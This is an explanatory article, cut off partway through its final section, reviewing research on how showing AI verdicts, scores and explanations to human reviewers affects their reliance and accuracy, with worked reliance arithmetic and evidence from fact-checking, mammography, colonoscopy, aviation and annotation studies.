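# Showing AI outputs to human reviewers: effects on trust and accuracy

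## What reviewers are shown, and how the effects are measured

Radiologists, grant assessors, fact-checkers and the people who grade the answers of language models (programs that generate text) all do review work, in which someone judges an item and that judgement stands. Increasingly, an automatic system has already assessed the same item, and the reviewer can be shown its assessment. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have run many experiments on the effects of showing it. An AI output here is anything the automatic system reports about the item, whether a verdict, a number, a reason or a piece of evidence. The reviewer is the person who makes or signs the final judgement.

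In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to check sentences that Google's Gemini model had written in reply to users. The rater marks a sentence, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not needing a source. A panel beside the sentence shows the AI's verdict (here "Accurate"), its confidence (perhaps 84%), a few lines of reasoning and some passages from web pages. The rater can read the passages and search for more, or click "Accurate" without doing either.

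The system splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a rating. It runs this process fifty times and discards any runs that fail a format check. The most common rating among the remaining runs becomes the verdict, and the share of runs that gave that rating becomes the confidence. If all fifty runs pass and 42 of them end in "Accurate", the panel shows 84%.

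The figure measures how consistently the system gives the same answer, not how often it is right. A system that makes the same mistake fifty times will show 100%. A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequency, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are true. Jain and colleagues checked their scores against careful human labels and found them fairly well calibrated, but the counting method does not guarantee this.

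### What can go on the screen, and when

A label gives only a verdict. A score places the item on a scale, such as 70 out of 100 for a grant proposal. A confidence figure gives the chance that a particular label is right. Stated overall accuracy describes the system ("right on 88% of past sentences") and is the same for every item. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, list it alongside observed accuracy, which reviewers learn by watching the system succeed and fail.

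An explanation gives reasons for a verdict, such as highlighted words in a hotel review or a paragraph of argument. Evidence is material that the reviewer can weigh without accepting any verdict, such as the web passages in the fact-checking panel. Jain and colleagues also tested a panel that contained only those passages.

Timing varies separately from content. In concurrent display, reviewers see the output together with the item, before they have judged it, while in judge-first display they see the output only after recording a provisional judgement. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that researchers mostly study the judge-first order, while many working systems show the output immediately because that is simpler and saves time. They also mention less common arrangements that show the output after a fixed delay or only on demand.

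Conditional display shows the output when a rule is met, for example when the reviewer's recorded answer and the AI label disagree. Ma and colleagues built rules that estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on each case and adapt the display accordingly. Selective disclosure is a policy of showing the output on some cases and withholding it on others. Routing lets the AI decide some cases with no reviewer involved. Jain and colleagues also used routing. They accepted the AI rating wherever its confidence exceeded 62% and gave people the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences.

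### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system in 1995 to study advice. A "judge" answers a question alone, receives advice, and then answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used a typical modern version. Participants read a short profile of an American, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation cited to show they had read it. Finally, they gave a second prediction and confidence rating. The difference between a participant's two answers measures the influence of the advice.

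For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice. An assessor who gives a proposal 60, sees an AI score of 80 and settles on 66 has a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants, whose advisers could be people or algorithms. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality.

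Under concurrent display, raters give no answer before seeing the AI output, so its influence can't be observed directly. A rater who marks a sentence "Accurate" while the panel shows "Accurate" may have followed the panel or may already have known the answer. To estimate the influence, Tejeda and colleagues had participants classify noisy pictures in alternating blocks, with and without AI help. The unaided blocks gave an estimate of how each person would have done alone on pictures of a given difficulty. If people alone get 60% of such pictures right, and 80% when shown a correct output, the output has corrected half of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. The estimated chance of switching to the AI answer is therefore 0.5, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Estimates from the full statistical model were close to what a second group of participants did in a judge-first version of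 the task.

The method assumes that people under concurrent display still form their own answer before considering the machine's. Whether they do is part of the dispute.

Most researchers avoid the problem by asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 empirical papers on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used this judge-first procedure and only four used a concurrent one (some used both). The judge-first procedure makes reliance easiest to measure, but it may also change how much people rely on the AI, because they have a reason to defend an answer they have just committed to. Twenty of the 22 papers also recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, so applying figures from such experiments to radiologists requires extrapolation.

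### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that the AI output is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, specifically how far the final judgement follows the output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, add trustworthiness, a property of the system that a person's trust may or may not match.

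Questionnaire scores and behaviour are loosely correlated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire scores and their tendency to follow the AI recommendation, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues asked two groups to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, showing one group plain AI verdicts and the other verdicts with highlighted words. Average trust on the questionnaire was nearly identical (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), but the second group accepted the AI's correction of their own mistakes 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the first.

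The usual aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right, so more trust is not in itself an improvement. This standard is demanding because a rater may correctly believe that a system is right 88% of the time and still have no idea which 12% of its verdicts to doubt.

### Two ratios from a hundred cases

Over-reliance means following an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Measuring either requires knowing the true answers and using them to sort the cases. In an invented example, a judge-first experiment has 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 80, and the reviewer's first answer is right on 70.

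| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 | agreement, both right |
| wrong | right | right | 8 | reviewer accepts a correction |
| wrong | right | wrong | 12 | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 7 | reviewer resists an error |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | agreement, both wrong |

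Schemmer and colleagues use only the middle four rows, where the reviewer's first answer and the output conflict, to calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct opposing outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong opposing outputs that the reviewer resists, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. A reviewer who always accepts the output scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never accepts it scores the reverse, so neither ratio means much on its own.

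The narrower count leaves out the 70 cases of agreement because they don't show whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on her own judgment. An older, broader count includes them and treats every wrong output that matches the final answer as over-reliance. On the same table, the broader count gives 13 out of 20, or 65%, and the narrower count gives 3 out of 10, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis found ten papers using each count, so two papers can report very different rates of "over-reliance" for identical behaviour. Only the broader count is available under concurrent display.

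Real figures are similar to the invented ones. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw plain verdicts scored 29.6% and 71.9%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI took its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By these figures, stubbornness is the more common fault, but asking people to make an initial choice, as this measure requires, may well encourage it.

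Researchers tend to attribute people's acceptance of wrong outputs to either automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking other evidence, as when the rater clicks "Accurate" without reading the web passages. It is common but not universal: Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers saw no sign of it in their participants in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. Anchoring is the influence of a first value or answer on later judgement, and it can affect even a diligent reviewer. For example, an assessor who would have given a proposal 60 sees an AI score of 80, reads every page, and gives it 72. Asking for her judgement first removes that anchor, but she may then anchor on her own 60. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) says this approach is likely to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance,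 a trade-off that has to be settled by tests comparing the two orders.

### When an output helps on average

The effect of a display on accuracy comes down to a short piece of accounting. Let p be the probability that the output is right. On cases where it is right, showing it raises reviewers' accuracy by b percentage points over what they would have managed alone. On cases where it is wrong, showing it lowers their accuracy by h points. The average change is then

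p × b − (1 − p) × h

which is positive when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × h. Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even condition:

p > h / (b + h)

In the hundred cases, the output corrected the reviewer on 8 of the 80 items where it was right, so b is 10 points. It misled her on 3 of the 20 where it was wrong, so h is 15 points. Showing her the output therefore raises her accuracy only if it is right more than 15/25, or 60%, of the time. It is right 80% of the time, so showing it raises her accuracy from 70% to 75%.

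The differences Berger and colleagues report across their ten datasets imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right (b) and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong (h). With effects of that size, advice improves accuracy overall if the AI is right in more than about 49% of cases. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so advice raised overall accuracy by about 3 points.

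The gain b and the loss h can be calculated from the two reliance ratios. The gain equals relative AI reliance times the share of right-output cases that the reviewer would have got wrong alone. The loss equals the share of wrong-output cases that she would have got right alone, times the fraction of those in which she defers to the AI. Good reviewers therefore have less to gain and more to lose. If the ratios stay at 40% and 70%, and a reviewer's unaided accuracy is the same whether or not the AI is right, then for a novice who is right 60% of the time, b is 16 and h is 18, and an output that is right 53% of the time breaks even. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, b is 4 and h is 27, so the output has to be right 87% of the time before it helps her.

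The condition also shows how much an experiment's result depends on its mix of cases. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they chose the sixteen test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough errors to study. Participants who saw plain verdicts went from 55.5% right alone to 53.9% with the AI. Their ratios imply a b of roughly 13 points and an h of roughly 16, again assuming equal unaided accuracy on both kinds of review. The break-even point is then about 54%, just above the AI's 50% accuracy on the test reviews. If participants had behaved the same way with the AI at its ordinary 86%, they would have gained about 9 points by the same arithmetic. Many experimenters include extra AI errors in their test sets for the same good reason, and their averages shouldn't be applied to ordinary use without this correction.

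An unchanged average can be misleading, because gains on some items can cancel out losses on others. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 items, and reviewers working alone get 70% right whether or not the AI does, for a total of 700. When they see the AI's output, they get 80% of the 800 right and 30% of the other 200, which is 640 plus 60, or 700 again. A report of "no effect on accuracy" would be true, but it would leave out the 80 correct judgements gained and the 80 lost. The losses are all on items that the AI got wrong and the reviewers would have got right alone, and catching those errors is the reason for having a reviewer in most settings.

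*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with another style of explanation, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Separating the results for right and wrong advice can also make an apparent success look weaker. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Explanations made participants somewhat more likely to follow the AI, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice, and there was no evidence that they helped anyone spot errors.

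The break-even condition treats all mistakes as equally serious, which few hospitals would do. If a missed cancer matters more than a needless recall, the calculation has to be done separately for scans with and without cancer, with each result weighted by how serious that type of mistake is.

An AI can help a reviewer without achieving complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. The reviewer in the hundred cases improved from 70% to 75%, but the AI alone scored 80%, so she would have been more accurate if she had always followed it. To beat 80%, she has to accept more of the AI's corrections while still resisting its errors. If she accepted 16 of the 20 corrections instead of 8, and still resisted 7 of the 10 errors, the pair would reach 83%.

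## The case for showing the output from the start

The argument for showing the AI output from the start begins with the decision theory result that extra information cannot, on average, lower the accuracy of a reviewer who weighs evidence correctly. After seeing the output, she can still give the answer she would have given without it. She changes that answer only when the output makes a different one more likely to be correct, so her expected accuracy either rises or stays the same.

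Suppose a fact-checker has read a sentence and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is accurate. She then sees the label "Inaccurate" from an AI that labels 85% of accurate sentences correctly, and 85% of inaccurate ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies her odds by how likely that label is for an accurate sentence relative to an inaccurate one:

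odds of accurate = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.41

probability of accurate = 0.41 / (1 + 0.41) ≈ 0.29

She should switch to "Inaccurate", which will be right about 71% of the time. Had the label been "Accurate", her confidence that the sentence was accurate would have risen from 70% to 93%. Averaged over both labels, she is right 85% of the time, compared with 70% without the AI. A colleague who was 95% sure that the sentence was accurate would drop to 77% on seeing "Inaccurate". He would keep his answer, so the label would neither help nor harm him.

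With two possible answers and an AI that is equally accurate on both, the calculation reduces to a simple rule: when they disagree, the reviewer should follow the AI if her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's accuracy. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, builds a model of paid annotators on the same cut-off. In his model the benefit of seeing the AI's answer is

gain in accuracy = share of items on which she switches × (chance that the AI is right − her average confidence in the answers she gives up)

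The result depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The reviewer has to know how often the AI is right on items like this one. If she believes the figure is 85% when it is 60%, she will switch at every disagreement and her accuracy will fall from 70% to 60%. She also has to notice when the AI relies on the same clue she does, because its agreement then adds little information. Finally, reading the output has to take her no time or effort.

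Even when all of this holds, the theorem only supports showing the output at some point, because a perfect reasoner would reach the same final answer whether she saw the label before or after forming her own view. The case for showing it from the start therefore needs evidence about real people, and practical arguments about time, search and neglected advice.

### Assisted people compared with unassisted people

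*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that AI help improves human judgement. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

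People with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. Assisted people did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

The second figure, which critics of human-AI teams often cite, is a better argument against having a reviewer than against showing her the output. Where the law or an institution's rules require a person to decide, the realistic alternative to an assisted reviewer is an unassisted one, so the first figure is more relevant. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about settings where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

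Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with help, a gain of 14 points, but they would have done better by copying the AI. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, better than either people or the AI alone. The pooled results follow the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

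Nearly all of those experiments were done before generative AI was widely used. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and barely overlaps with the earlier set. People with AI assistance again did better than people without it, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experimenters tested the AI alone.

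The newer estimate of the gain should be discounted somewhat. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard check for missing studies found none. The estimate also combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, and effects varied widely between experiments. But crowd workers benefited less than other participants, so experiments that recruit them may understate what professionals would gain. That comparison is exploratory, since crowd workers also tend to do different tasks.

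Both meta-analyses compare people who had AI help with people who had none, regardless of when they saw the AI's output. They support showing the output, but they can't show whether reviewers should see it before making their own judgment.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest clinical test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in which researchers at Lund University and their colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...* that an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists saw in the worklist and on the image monitor from the start. For scores of 8 and above,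 the system also marked suspicious areas and scored each one, but radiologists saw these marks only when they turned them on at the end of the reading. The overall score was therefore shown concurrently, while the display of the marks was close to judge-first.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a last screening.

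| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Screening caught 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80%, and 262 of 355 in the other group, a sensitivity of 74%.

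The result for interval cancers is less certain. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The rate in the AI group could plausibly be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that it was no more than 20% higher, and they did. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those may never have caused harm, and as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

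A larger problem with using MASAI as evidence for display is that the trial also changed how cases were routed. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, so the average mammogram had 1.15 readings in the AI group and 2.07 in the other group. The researchers also told radiologists to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The extra cancers detected could have come from the visible score, the marks, the recall instruction or the focus of second readings on high-risk cases, and the trial can't separate these effects.

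AI can improve screening without showing its output to the radiologists who first read the images. *ScreenTrustCAD*, another prospective study, used the AI as an independent third reader and kept its results from the two radiologists. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. MASAI at least shows that a whole working procedure with a visible score can be safe, and that any harm the score did to radiologists' judgement was too small to cancel the procedure's benefits.

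Trials of colonoscopy come closer to testing display alone. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel, looking for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), while the AI flags suspected ones. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Much of the difference in the first trial was in small adenomas, and neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

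To find an adenoma during a colonoscopy, a doctor mostly has to notice it, and an AI flag is most useful while she can still look at the spot. If she had to give a provisional judgement before seeing the flag, she would have to stop or go back. Showing the output immediately therefore has a practical advantage when the reviewer is searching. It may not have that advantage when she already has the whole item in front of her, as with a grant proposal or a single factual claim.

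### Time saved without better accuracy

A reviewer who sees the AI output may also reach the same standard faster. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested this in a 2026 study, which the medical news outlet EMJ summarises in *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read 1,861 chest X-rays from 1,200 patients. Each read the cases once without AI and once with each of four commercial AI systems, in random order, with at least two weeks between sessions.

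None of the four systems improved overall accuracy. Three of the five radiologists became faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with some systems because of additional false positives.

Supporters of immediate display can fairly count the saved minutes as a benefit, particularly where radiologists are scarce. But readers can save time either by finding things sooner or by checking less, and reading time alone doesn't show which happened. These readers were more confident but no more accurate, and they produced more false positives, so it is plausible that at least some of them checked less.

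Other systems have done better. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study of 296 patients in which AI assistance cut interpretation time by 18.3% and raised the quality scores of radiologists' reports. The system drafts a structured report, so radiologists may have saved some of that time by writing less. Report quality also differs from diagnostic accuracy.

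### When people ignore good advice

People who favour showing the output early tend to worry more that reviewers will rely on it too little than that they will accept it blindly. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors may be due to chance, and the final diagnoses left out most of what the model could have contributed.

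Almog's field experiment tested a social reason for this neglect. In July 2025 he used Upwork, an online labour market, to hire 450 freelancers with data annotation experience. They sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". After choosing a category, each worker saw the AI's choice and could switch to it if it was different. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true, and that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people.

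A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge them on their likely accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

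| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew that the specialist could see their reliance switched less often and made more mistakes. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. When Almog took the private group's decisions and cancelled 14% of the switches at random, that group's gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3.

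Workers often under-relied on the AI even in private. Before seeing its answer, they were right on about 55% of images, and they disagreed with it on 47%. The AI was right on 85% of images, so when they disagreed, it must have been right at least two-thirds of the time and the worker no more than about a fifth of the time. Workers in the private group still kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements. Only about a quarter of them reached the 85% they would have scored by always switching to the AI's answer. They knew the AI's overall accuracy, so ignorance of it can't explain the shortfall.

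Almog tried to ease workers' fear of looking dependent on the AI by telling half of the visible group that the specialist already knew about their strong work record, but this made no measurable difference. He later asked returning workers to score one another's profiles, and their pay depended on choosing accurate partners. They lowered a profile's score more for three additional switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Workers who expected a penalty for relying on the AI were apparently predicting how they would score others.

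The experiment had workers answer before seeing the AI's output, so it doesn't show that immediate display would have led to better decisions. It does suggest a possible drawback of asking for a first answer. Almog chose that order partly because it let him track every switch and made the tracking obvious to workers. If workers saw the output from the start, a supervisor would need much longer to work out who depends on the AI. An organisation that records first answers may discourage people from correcting them, unless it keeps those records from whoever assesses performance.

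### The cost of withholding

Opponents of immediate display reply that reviewers do worse when the output is wrong, even if their accuracy improves on average. Sánchez cites reading experiments that support this, in which accuracy dropped sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, although he considers them weaker evidence than the large trials. The free-information argument does not rebut this objection, because it depends on reviewers discounting the output by the right amount, which the readers in these experiments evidently did not do.

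Withholding the output also leads to mistakes, but they are harder to see. An investigator can trace a mistake to a misleading label, but a correction that the reviewer never received leaves no record. At the rates Berger and colleagues report across ten pooled datasets, showing the AI's answer on 1,000 items produces about 42 additional correct judgements where the AI is right and loses about 12 where it is wrong. Hiding the answer from everyone would therefore lose more correct judgements than it saved.

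Those figures come from people who had already given a first answer, and the losses may be larger when reviewers see the output from the beginning. Whether to show it also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Hiding the output becomes the better choice if a mistake caused by the AI matters more than about three and a half times as much as one the AI would have prevented. A hospital that keeps radiologists mainly to catch the cancers its AI misses might reasonably weigh errors that way, but a fact-checking team working through thousands of routine claims probably would not.

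## The case for having the reviewer judge first

Seeing an AI's output before forming a view can change where a reviewer looks, how long she looks and what she counts as suspicious. If it does, her judgement is no longer independent of the AI's. Supporters of judge-first display want to record her judgement before the AI can influence it.

A reviewer's independent judgment matters most on the items the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone would find 7 of those 10. If she reads as carefully with the AI as without it, she and the AI both miss 3. If she looks less closely because the AI flagged nothing, and finds only 4, they both miss 6.

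Agreement between the reviewer and the AI is also weaker evidence if the AI's label influenced the reviewer's judgment. The fact-checker who was 70% sure of a sentence became 93% sure when the AI agreed because she treated her own reading and the label as separate evidence. If she had seen the label first and it had influenced her reading, she would have counted the label twice.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

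Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Over the eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

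The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. These are commission errors, and nearly a quarter of the students made all six.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire to check. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

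Excessive trust doesn't fully explain the students' errors, because on average they underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that its instructions were right 82% of the time when they were right 94% of the time. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, telling students during training that they must verify every instruction, and displaying "Verify" beside each instruction, but none of these reduced errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but made no difference to omission errors. If people who know they should check still don't, that is a good argument for changing the procedure.

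Still, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped more on the 88 events where it worked properly than it hurt on the other 12. Having the reviewer judge first is meant to keep most of that help while avoiding the harm.

### The second-reader rule in mammography

The FDA had already written this sequence into its approval of ImageChecker, a mammography system with computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD software marks suspicious areas on a scan. The *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) says that ImageChecker brings these areas to the radiologist's attention after she has completed her initial reading. The FDA (2002) used the same wording for another system, MammoReader.

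Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe the rule for radiologists who judged before seeing the software's marks. A radiologist who had decided to recall a woman for more tests was not supposed to reverse that decision because the software had marked nothing. The marks could therefore lead to extra recalls but not cancel any, so in theory the software could not cause anyone to miss a cancer.

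In practice, Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, even among readers who said they distrusted it. A reader might openly break the rule against dropping a recall when no mark appears. She might also put off deciding about a mildly suspicious patch until she knew whether the software had marked it, when without the software she would have recalled the woman. Or she might search less thoroughly because she had learned from experience that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer.

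One remedy is to make readers record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this could fail or even backfire, because the extra step adds time pressure and hurried readers search less. Readers may also set a higher bar for recalling a patient at first, knowing they can reconsider once the marks appear. A judge-first rule therefore depends on reviewers treating their first answer as one they would sign.

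American clinics adopted CAD widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit its supporters had assumed. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, blames this partly on how radiologists used it. He still advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". Either weak software or loosely followed rules could explain CAD's disappointing record, so that record doesn't settle whether he is right.

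### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt snap judgements, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs doctors have long used. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

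The experiment had six conditions, and each participant worked under one or two of them. One condition had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the other three, which were forcing designs, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

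| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Output shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. People with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy was practically the same whether the output appeared at once or after a delay, so the forcing designs must have reduced accuracy on the meals that the AI got right. A rough estimate from the figures is that people chose correctly on those meals about 72% of the time with immediate display and 67% with forcing. If that estimate is right, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about four-fifths of the time.

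Only one of the three forcing designs had people judge first, and the experiment found no significant differences among the three. The results support interrupting people before they accept an answer, but they don't show that judging first is what helps.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex than immediate display (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and liked the system slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78), but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so satisfaction surveys could lead designers to choose the riskier display.

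The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Where radiologists look when the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that an AI output can change how a reviewer searches. The study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham and published in *Radiology*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme in Britain, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, and six weeks later judged the same 60 with a commercial system that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of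 which the AI had missed, and 20 mammograms without cancer, 14 of which it had wrongly marked.

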